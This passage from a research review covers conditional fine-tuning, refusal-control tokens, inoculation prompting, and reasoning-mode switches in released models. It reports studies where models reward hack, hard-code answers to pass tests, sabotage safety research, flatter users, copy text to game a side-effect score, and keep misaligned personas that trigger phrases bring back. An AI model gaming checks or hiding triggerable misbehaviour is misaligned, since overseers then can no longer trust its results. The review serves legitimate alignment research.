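| Tokens without "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens with the learned "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and instructions together | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Separately trained adapters, merged | 81.5% | 44.8% | 17.6% |

The learned "and" clearly helps, and it works with three behaviours even though it was trained only on pairs. Scores are lower on new combinations at least partly because some of them are harder. For example, title case is awkward in German, which already capitalises every noun. Scores for written instructions fell by a similar amount, and unfamiliarity can't explain that drop because written instructions needed no training.

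The advantage of tokens over instructions is less general. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, tokens alone did slightly worse than instructions alone, although using both beat instructions alone on all seven models. In a test of four behaviours at once with a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 53.5% for tokens, 64.4% for instructions and 67.5% for both. Changing only the order of the tokens could move accuracy by 60 percentage points, compared with about 20 for instructions.

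*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses learned tokens to control refusals. For instance, a developer might want a model to discuss alcohol with adults but not with children. The researchers trained a small group of tokens for each of five categories: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. Training teaches the model to give a standard refusal when a request falls into an active category. For other requests, training keeps the model's predictions close to those it would make without the tokens, which discourages unnecessary refusals.

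Mainstream models normally answer the test requests, so the refusals had to come from the added controls. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with one and four active categories. "Over-refusal" is the share of requests outside the active categories that the model refused.

| Method | Correct refusals, one category | Over-refusal | Correct refusals, four categories | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
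| Written instruction | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Five tokens per category | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

The tokens controlled refusals far better than the written instruction, especially when several categories were active. Part of this gap comes from extra information, because the tokens and the adapter were trained on examples of what to refuse, while the instruction was a summary written by GPT-5. The adapter is a fairer comparison for the tokens. It refused almost as reliably as they did but turned down more harmless requests.

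MOSAIC's success with four categories is weaker evidence that learned tokens combine freely, because Peng and colleagues trained on combinations of every size. When they trained each category separately, correct refusals fell to about 50% with two active categories and 33% with three, roughly the rates expected if only one category's tokens had any effect. But when they added a third category to a model that already had two, it still refused correctly 99.4% of the time, with 2.1% over-refusal.

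Ordinary conditional supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights as well as its control tokens, so it can teach the model to write in ways it previously couldn't. A token trained for a frozen model mainly brings out an existing ability. However, changing the weights for one setting can also affect how the model writes under other settings or with none. Freezing the weights avoids this and requires training far fewer parameters, about 20,000 for each MOSAIC category compared with 33.6 million for the adapter. These two studies are good evidence that a model can respond precisely to learned tokens, but SteerLM's finer scales of quality and humour are a different and probably harder case.

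### Benchmarks that include side effects

Chang and colleagues applied their measures to text rewriting, using 64 texts with 32 requests each, such as making a text slightly longer and much more formal. Each request changed three of four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama 3.3 70B had a median distance from the target of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing the properties at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.72, so most of the change was in unrequested directions. Larger models were more accurate in how much they changed the text, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

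When asked to make a text harder without changing its formality, the model tended to make it more formal too. Its error was 0.40 when asked to change both properties in the same direction and 0.54 when asked to change them in opposite directions. These models received ordinary instructions, but a model trained on labelled text could easily learn the same association between difficulty and formality.

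More detailed prompts did little to reduce the side effects. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B came closer to the target than GPT-4.1 did with one (0.40 against 0.43). The smaller model could evidently write suitable texts but rarely did so on the first try.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for getting close to the target, controlling only reading difficulty and formality. The average distance fell from 0.30 to 0.12, while the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. After training, the model had about as many side effects when asked to move the two properties in opposite directions as when asked to move them together. This was mainly because side effects increased from 0.22 to 0.32 on the easier requests, which moved the properties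 together, while they barely fell on the harder ones. Chang and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as progress in separating the properties.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of side effects, including effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to attacks. It compares 23 ways of getting two Gemma 2 models to express a given concept. Most are forms of activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall, and stronger steering generally did more damage.

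Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. For the smaller model, a prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the relevance of the replies by 0.11. A fine-tuned adapter raised the concept score by 1.08 but lowered relevance by 0.30. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for one concept at a time, without control tokens, so this is only indirect evidence about labelled training. Still, a study that measured only the concept score would have ranked the adapter first.

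### What automatic scores can miss

SteerLM's low toxicity score at setting 0 suggests that the model was polite, but not necessarily safe, because Perspective might well give a low score to calm, accurate instructions for causing harm.

Chang and colleagues chose rule-based measures so that they wouldn't mistake errors in judging for errors in writing. These measures are easy to check but narrow. For example, the reading difficulty score depends on word and sentence length, so a model can raise it by joining sentences without making the ideas harder.

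A model can also get a good side-effect score by returning the original text unchanged, since a copy has no side effects. Before reinforcement learning, the small Llama model failed this way on 13% of requests, which improved its score. Training with a reward based only on side effects improved the score from 0.147 to 0.025, but the model became worse at making the requested changes.

Language models can judge qualities that rules can't capture, but they have biases, such as GPT-4's tendency to rate long answers higher. In the study of steering tokens, a program checked whether each request was met, and a larger Qwen model then rated the quality of the replies that passed. Replies produced with tokens and with instructions both averaged 4.9 out of 5, which leaves almost no room to detect a difference. The same Qwen model had written the answers used to train the tokens, so it may have given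 higher ratings to replies that resembled its own.

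## Experiments that label unwanted behaviour to keep it out of default use

Most labelled fine-tuning is meant to make a behaviour available on request, but a label can also help keep a behaviour out of ordinary use. Researchers call this second use inoculation prompting. Suppose a company has a set of replies that solve customers' problems well but also flatter the customers. It can put the instruction "Flatter the customer" before every reply, fine-tune on the result and leave the instruction out when customers use the model. Ideally, the model learns to solve the problems and flatters people only when told to.

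The bad token that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining has a similar purpose, but their data also contained text labelled good. In the basic form of inoculation prompting, every training example has the same prefix, so the prefix doesn't help predict which kind of reply will follow. A model that always flatters fits the data as well as one that flatters only on request, so the result depends on how the model generalises to prompts without the prefix.

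### Fine-tuning on flawed examples

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked on the idea separately and published it in October 2025 in two papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompt was "You always respond in Spanish", the model later gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English under the neutral prompt "Be concise", although the training data contained no such answers. When the training prompt was an instruction to use capitals instead, 96% of the answers were in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The first result was less robust, since the share of answers in capitalised English fell to 35% under "You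 are a helpful assistant".

Tan and colleagues ran more practical tests on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, mild cheating and odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated misaligned answers in tests without it. The models still wrote insecure code, probably because the prompt described general malice rather than the coding errors.

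A more specific prompt saying that the code often had subtle errors also worked. A placebo prompt with almost the same wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. On two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the inoculated models did about as well as models fine-tuned without the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues ran four experiments in which the data taught a useful skill along with a bad habit:

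| Model | Training data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes one test by hard-coding the answer | Write code that works only on this test | More correct programs and less hard-coding |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance always go with high ratings | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | The best wording restored most of the lost accuracy |
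| Gemma 2B | Maths answers that agree with a user who is always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Write a mean reply | Less abuse and slightly more persuasive replies |

As controls, Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, and ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. Both did worse than inoculation. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more coding problems correctly than before training, even though every training example contained a cheating solution. The researchers think the model learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

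The effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. For example, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct much less effective. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the maths model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on sycophantic replies. The model scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy without inoculation and 5.6 with a single fixed prompt, an average over nine prompts that were each tested alone. They also trained the model on malicious replies written entirely in capitals, using the capitals to represent a harmless skill. A single prompt blocked nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals. Choosing at random among three prompts reduced malice from 91.9 to 31.5 and capitals from 99.4% to 54.8%.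 Inoculation can therefore suppress much of what a developer wants to keep, though Grant and colleagues say that training on the prompts as well as the replies made this side effect stronger.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with tests that a model could cheat. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved on other tasks, for example by sabotaging safety research.

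The team then changed the system prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable. They used the new prompt both when the models generated their attempts and when they learned from them, but left it out of the evaluations. The models still learned to hack, but they misbehaved less on other tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

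Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With an added statement that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, models still cheated but scored about the same for misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. However, in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

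In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt hinted at the loophole, as it had in training, and almost never without the hint.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model without this training. Its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. At this scale, teaching the model beforehand that cheating is acceptable was not an effective substitute for saying so in the training prompt.

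### Why a prefix might protect the default behaviour

The usual explanation is that training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong. If the prefix already makes flattery likely, flattering replies produce little error, so training does less to make the model more flattering in general.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a simple equation. They measure how strongly a trait appears with and without the prefix, and assume that training brings the model up to the level in the data when the prefix is present. Then

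change without the prefix = k × (level in the data − level the prefix produces before training)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the prefix. Suppose the training replies score 90 for flattery, the original model scores 10 and k is 0.9. A prefix that raises the original model's score to 80 leaves a gap of 10, so default flattery rises by 9 points, to 19. An irrelevant prefix leaves a gap of 80, so default flattery rises by 72 points, to 82.

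The equation also applies to the skill the developer wants, so the model learns less of that skill if the prefix brings it out too. Wichers and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini on replies with two traits. When the replies were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training preserved almost all of the playfulness and removed almost all of the brevity. When the replies were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked both traits, since playful replies also tend to be warm. Across 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was usually close to 1.

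*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about DPO. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does. If an instruction already makes flattery likely under the reference model, there is less reward left for learning it.

Several results support the explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that, in the four settings where the comparison worked, prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered the model's prediction error on malicious replies. Random and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, leaving 97% and 95% of the malice.

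Tan and colleagues also built an association from scratch. They first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German, then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice". Afterwards, a second character, Bob, kept speaking the Spanish it had learned earlier. Without the first stage, Bob switched to German even though the training used the same prompt.

Other results fit the equation less well. None of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues used with the Qwen 2 base model made it cheat before training, yet they still protected it. By the equation, they should have worked no better than unrelated instructions. Perhaps the model quickly learned during training to connect the instruction with cheating.

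Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of inoculation prompting's effect arises because any fixed phrase in the training data can become a cue for everything the model learns there, good or bad. In some of their seven experiments, an irrelevant prompt also suppressed traits, and a fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted trait. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted trait but brought back much of the unwanted one. On insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection against misalignment entirely.

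These experiments used small models and one training run per result, so the details are uncertain. The irrelevant prompts also had inconsistent effects, and in the experiment with Spanish and capitals they made the traits generalise better. Still, if a study compares training with and without an inoculation prompt but doesn't test an irrelevant prompt, an effect that seems to come from the prompt's meaning may be one that any fixed phrase would have had.

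The explanation also suggests when inoculation will be weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour before training, possibly because the model refused. Asking the model to play a villain worked better. Inoculation also prevents a behaviour more easily than it removes one. When Grant and colleagues continued training a model that was already strongly malicious, using three inoculation prompts lowered its malice score by only 0.7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with training without them.

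### Later prompts that bring the behaviour back

If training has tied a behaviour to the prefix, putting the prefix back should restore the behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, after training Qwen models on five sets of bad advice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the prefix "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The table compares the trained models' results with and without the prefix.

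| Behaviour | Prefix left out | Prefix present |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after bad advice (Kwon and colleagues) | 1.2% | 48.1% |
| Giving its name as Hitler (Dubiński and colleagues) | Almost never | Nearly 100% |
| Misaligned answers from the Hitler-trained models (Dubiński and colleagues) | 6% | 13% |
| Cheating on coding tests (*Countdown-Code*) | Almost never | Nearly 100% |

Without inoculation, the second and third figures were 31% and 11%. Inoculation therefore reduced both behaviours in default use, but with the prefix present it made them more common than before.

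Some of this is obedience, since a prompt that calls the model evil implies that it should behave badly. The more worrying cases involve prompts that don't call for bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The Hitler persona returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back.

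Kwon and colleagues found that similarity in a model's internal activity predicted which prompts were risky more reliably than similarity in wording. They compared the model's activity under each test prompt, just before it answered, with its activity on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the amount of bad behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The correlations for similarity between the prompts' texts were 0.67 and 0.51. For a harmless habit of writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 in both models for internal activity and slightly negative for text. A developer could use the internal measure to choose prompts for safety tests, although the correlations don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour.

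How the developer collects the training replies also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly. When another model had written the wrong answers, the prefix later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the prefix, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts produced none. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when the training replies included written reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same replies. Anthropic's models also learned from their own attempts and used reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked well there. But Anthropic's main result comes from evaluations without the training prompt, so it doesn't rule out behaviour that the prompt could still trigger.

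### Drawing a sharper boundary

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the prefix informative again by putting the inoculation prompt only on examples that show the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a neutral prompt, an unrelated statement or an instruction not to show the trait. With this change, a narrower range of prompts brought the trait back, and the model kept more of the wanted behaviour. The method is close to ordinary conditional fine-tuning because the model is also trained on examples where the label is absent or negated. Unlike basic inoculation, it requires the developer to know which examples are clean.

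Another remedy replaces the written instruction with a learned token that users cannot type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested 1,040 typed system prompts on a Qwen model trained on bad sports advice, and none put it in the same internal state as the token. But on coding tests, typed descriptions of hard-coding still triggered it in two of three models, and the method failed on sycophancy and abusive replies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token and found that English synonyms for it, or sentences that negated it, often still produced misaligned behaviour.

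*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the prefix as an accidental trigger and tests further training that teaches the model to give its normal, harmless answer even when the prefix is present. This training covers only the triggers the developer thinks to include.

SteerLM's developers suggested keeping some settings from ordinary users. A company can block the label strings for those settings, but the inoculation experiments suggest that ordinary sentences may sometimes have the same effect as a blocked label. The risk is probably smaller for SteerLM because its training data also contained many replies labelled as harmless, but nobody appears to have tested this.

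### Filtering out the bad examples

The strongest objection to all of these methods is that the model still learns the unwanted behaviour, and someone may find a way to trigger it. Leaving out the bad examples would avoid teaching the behaviour. Inoculation can also make a model more compliant with bad requests. After inoculated training on cheating code, Qwen 2.5 7B cheated more readily when asked and followed more harmful instructions than the same model trained without inoculation. Wichers and colleagues saw increases of this kind in two of their six models. The magic-token models of Si and colleagues keep an unrestricted mode on purpose, so access control matters even more for them.

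Filtering out bad examples also discards whatever else they could teach, and in the coding experiment of Wichers and colleagues it would have left no data. It requires a detector that finds nearly every bad example, whereas inoculation requires only a description of the problem. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation on data in which half the examples contained a secret trigger followed by insecure code. A prompt saying that the assistant was malicious only when an unusual token appeared made the trigger much less effective, even though it identified neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples.

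An incomplete filter can also leave behind misbehaviour that standard tests miss. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment of this kind. A developer with an imperfect filter may therefore have a hidden problem and not know what to test for, while one who uses inoculation at least knows one likely trigger.

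This argument is weaker when a reliable detector exists and filtering would leave plenty of clean data. Filtering is then the safer choice, because no prompt can bring back a behaviour that the model never learned. Inoculation also offers little protection against bad behaviour that the developer doesn't know about in advance. The two approaches can work together. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation had nearly the same effect, within three percentage points, on models with curated pretraining data as on a model with unfiltered data.

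## Released models with switchable modes

For PaLM 2, a language model released in 2023, Google marked a fraction of the pretraining data with control tokens for toxicity, much as Korbak and colleagues did in small research models. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open collection of pretraining text, points out that Google used Perspective to identify toxic text but did not give the threshold, the unit of text it scored, or enough detail about the control tokens. The unit matters because Korbak and colleagues had much better results with sentences than with whole documents. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer thought control tokens were worth using, but without these details it is hard to tell which version of the method its results support.

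Apart from research models such as OpenChat and SteerLM, later releases have mostly used labels to control reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes over thousands of tokens. This helps with hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones, so developers let users turn it down or off. A program can label each training reply by checking whether it contains a block of reasoning, so the labels cost almost nothing and don't depend on raters who might disagree.

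### Four open models from 2025

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which covers a small open model, describe their labelled data in some detail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how to use the models' mode setting but not what data was used to train the models to follow it.

| Model | What the user writes | Labelled fine-tuning data | Later training |
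|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | "/think" or "/no_think" in a message or the system prompt | The model's own reasoning replies and a separate set of direct replies | Reinforcement learning that also rewards obeying the flag |
| Llama-Nemotron | "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt | About 33 million examples, with both kinds of reply to many prompts | Reinforcement learning or preference training, depending on the model |
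| SmolLM3 | "/think" or "/no_think" in the system prompt | 0.8 billion tokens with reasoning and 1 billion without | A variant of DPO, then blending of model weights |
| gpt-oss | "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high" in the system prompt | Not described | Reinforcement learning, with no account of how it taught the levels |

### Qwen3 before and after reinforcement learning

The Qwen team began with a model that could already reason and fine-tuned it on both reasoning replies and direct replies. The model wrote the reasoning replies, and the team selected from them. The direct replies covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role play. Some reasoning examples had no flag, because reasoning is the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted flags at random, and each reply followed the most recent flag.

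The two sets covered different tasks, so the prompt alone partly indicated whether the model should reason, which weakened the training signal for using the label. The random flags in conversations should have reduced this problem.

Each direct reply in the training data started with an empty reasoning block. Software can therefore insert the empty block and have the model continue from there, which makes the block a second control token. Inserting the block prevents reasoning more reliably than the flag does, because it doesn't depend on the model leaving the block empty.

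The team measured flag-following on its own test of conversations with flags inserted at random. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's score on this test and some of its other results.

| Test | Before adding the switch | After labelled fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the flag | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths), reasoning on | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
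| AIME 2024, reasoning off | – | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), reasoning on | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests), reasoning on | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Questions with false premises, reasoning on | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

If the first row is the percentage of correct switches, the model failed about one switch in nine after labelled fine-tuning and about one in ninety after reinforcement learning. A model that ignored the flags might still score around 50, which makes 88.7 less impressive. Even so, supervised training taught the model most of the control, and rewarding it for obeying the flag made that control reliable.

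Combining the modes could have caused the falls in maths and programming scores. The Qwen team instead suspects that training on a broader range of general tasks in the last two stages may have weakened specialised skills. It accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model. A comparison model trained on the same general tasks without the direct mode would separate the two explanations, but the team did not report one. The maths exam has only 30 problems, so the fall of 2.4 points is equivalent to less than one problem.

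For six smaller Qwen3 models, the team used distillation, which takes less compute and has a small model learn from a larger one. Each small model first trained on a larger model's replies in both modes, a form of conditional supervised fine-tuning. It then wrote its own replies in one mode or the other, and the team then trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to the larger model's.

Qwen3 also lets users limit the number of reasoning tokens, which the software enforces without using a label. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The Qwen team did not train the model on such interruptions. The team suggests that the model can answer from unfinished reasoning because it has learned to answer both with and without reasoning. Scores on four benchmarks rose smoothly as the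 limit increased.

### Paired replies in Llama-Nemotron

To teach the off setting, NVIDIA took prompts from its reasoning data and had other models answer them directly. Many prompts therefore appear twice, each time with a different label and reply. This should make the label more useful than Qwen's separate sets of tasks would, but neither developer compared the two approaches.

The labels also separated the replies by the model that generated them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated most or all of the reasoning replies, while models such as Llama 3.3 70B generated the direct ones. The setting could therefore also change other traits that differed between these models, such as style or accuracy, as with OpenChat's source labels.

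The data contained more than seven times as many direct replies as reasoning ones, though reasoning replies are usually much longer. The science data had no direct replies. The table compares two of the models after supervised fine-tuning and at release, with an ordinary Llama model of the same family for reference. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and MATH500 is a set of maths problems.

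| Model and test | Fine-tuned, on | Fine-tuned, off | Released, on | Released, off | Ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (8B), MATH500 | 94.4 | 38.0 | 95.4 | 36.6 | 50.4 |
| Nano (8B), GPQA | 53.5 | 33.3 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 25.3 |
| Super (49B), MATH500 | 93.2 | 76.8 | 96.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| Super (49B), GPQA | 63.8 | 46.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

The gap between the settings was already large after supervised fine-tuning, which is good evidence that labelled examples can teach the switch by themselves. The gap also appears on science questions, so the off setting seems to have carried over to a subject where the model was trained only on reasoning examples. But accuracy only indirectly measures whether the models follow the switch, and NVIDIA did not report how often they used the requested mode, so there are no figures comparable to Qwen's 88.7 and 98.9.

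In its off setting, the small model was worse at maths than the ordinary Llama model but better at science. The larger model roughly matched its ordinary counterpart on both tests. This could mean that a small model has less capacity for two modes, but NVIDIA also trained the two sizes differently.

Later training reinforced the switch in some of the models. NVIDIA gave Nano a round of preference training with both system prompts, partly to improve control. It trained Ultra, the largest model, using GRPO with one reward for correct answers and another for format. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags when reasoning was on and to omit the tags when it was off. The model could still omit the tags and work through the problem in its visible answer.

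### SmolLM3's open recipe

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model with flags and empty reasoning blocks similar to Qwen3's. Hugging Face first trained it on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning data without the flags, then made four passes over 1.8 billion tokens with them. Reasoning examples were scarce for subjects such as everyday conversation, so the team used Qwen3-32B to write some.

The next stage used anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO, with pairs for both modes. For the reasoning pairs, the team treated Qwen3-32B's reply as better than Qwen3-0.6B's. The team then blended the resulting weights nine to one with those of an earlier checkpoint to recover the model's ability to handle long documents.

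The finished model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 with reasoning and 9.3% without it, and 41.7% and 35.7% on GPQA. Turning reasoning on or off changes what the model can do, but Hugging Face did not report how often the model follows the flags, either before or after preference training. Its recipe is detailed enough for outsiders to measure this and to try other data mixtures.

### Reasoning levels in gpt-oss

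OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels instead of an on-off switch. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning methods similar to those for o3, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI says it trained the models to support these levels and that a higher level produces longer reasoning on average. That training could have been labelled fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a different length penalty at each level, or both. The keywords that set the level look like control tokens, but the model card doesn't give enough detail to tell how the models learned what they mean.

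The levels have a large effect. On AIME 2025 without tools, the larger model scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The effect was less predictable on other tasks. On simulated airline customer service, the smaller model scored 32.0% at low, 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

The same level can also mean very different amounts of reasoning. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias, found that the larger gpt-oss model averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort, with a median of zero, and 86 at medium. OpenAI reports that the smaller model averages more than 20,000 tokens per problem on competition maths. A level therefore sets how much the model reasons relative to the task, rather than a fixed length.

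### What remains when reasoning is off

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested whether models stop reasoning when users switch it off. On yes-or-no questions, Qwen3 models usually gave only the answer. On multiple-choice and especially open-ended questions, they often included relevant reasoning in the reply. DeepSeek and GPT models showed the same pattern with reasoning off or at its minimum. Gemini never gave only the answer on any of the three question types.

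The off setting may still be working as intended when this happens, because the Qwen team trained it to produce an empty reasoning block, not a bare answer, and a direct reply to an open question can reasonably include an explanation. But a user who turns reasoning off to save money may still pay for some reasoning in the answer, and a test that only looks for the reasoning block will miss it.

Changing how much a model reasons can also change its behaviour in ways the user didn't ask for. The final Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 with reasoning off on the team's test of whether it followed length requests, but only 73.5 with reasoning on. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examined how models interpret "some" and "or". For example, "Some guests left" usually implies that not all of them did. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to draw this kind of implication from one or both words. In *BiasTrace*,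 raising gpt-oss from low to medium effort reduced biased answers.

### Qwen's separate models

In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, the Qwen team gave up the combined design. It announced that it would train separate models "so we can get the best quality possible", as quoted by VentureBeat. An Instruct model would answer directly and a Thinking model would always reason. According to Qwen's model card, the large Thinking version supports only thinking mode.

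The new 235-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 51.8 on LiveCodeBench, up from 32.9 for its predecessor, and 83.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, up from 75.2. These gains are large, but they don't establish how much the switch had lowered quality, because any other changes to the updated model's data or training could also have contributed.

Some of the improvement may have come from more reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter Instruct model and found that it wrote more than 9,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024. If the larger Instruct model behaves similarly, comparing it with the original Qwen3's off setting partly compares long reasoning with short answers. Adding "/no_think" to the 4-billion-parameter model, which isn't meant to have a switch, reduced its output only to 7,950 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, or two problems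 out of 30.

Later Qwen models combined the two modes again. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 models in both thinking and non-thinking modes, and *Entertain, then Cancel* switched reasoning off and on in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. This suggests that the quality problem was either fixable or worth accepting for the convenience of a single model. The 2025 decision to split the modes is therefore weaker evidence that combining them causes a lasting reduction in quality.

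### Effort settings in late 2026

Many current models offer several levels of reasoning effort. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data tasks, GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Other models were less consistent. The table gives average scores for five models.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
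| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | Same as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | Same as high |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | Same as high | 20.5 | 25.4 |

More effort can hurt for practical reasons. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max has a shorter context window than the other models, so longer reasoning fills it sooner. The entries marked "same as high" reflect that some services accept a setting the model doesn't have and substitute the nearest one, so a menu can offer more choices than the model has modes.

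The name of an effort setting is also a poor guide to how much a model will reason. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 79 reasoning tokens at low effort, while GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 15. No reasoning tokens were reported for Gemini 4 Argon at its low setting. Providers count tokens differently, so the Gemini figure isn't directly comparable, but the two GPT figures suggest that "low" can change meaning between versions of the same product.

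For closed models, such tests show what a setting does but not how the developer implemented it. The service might put a trained label in the prompt, add an ordinary instruction, cut the reasoning short or send the request to a different model, and all of these could look the same to a user.

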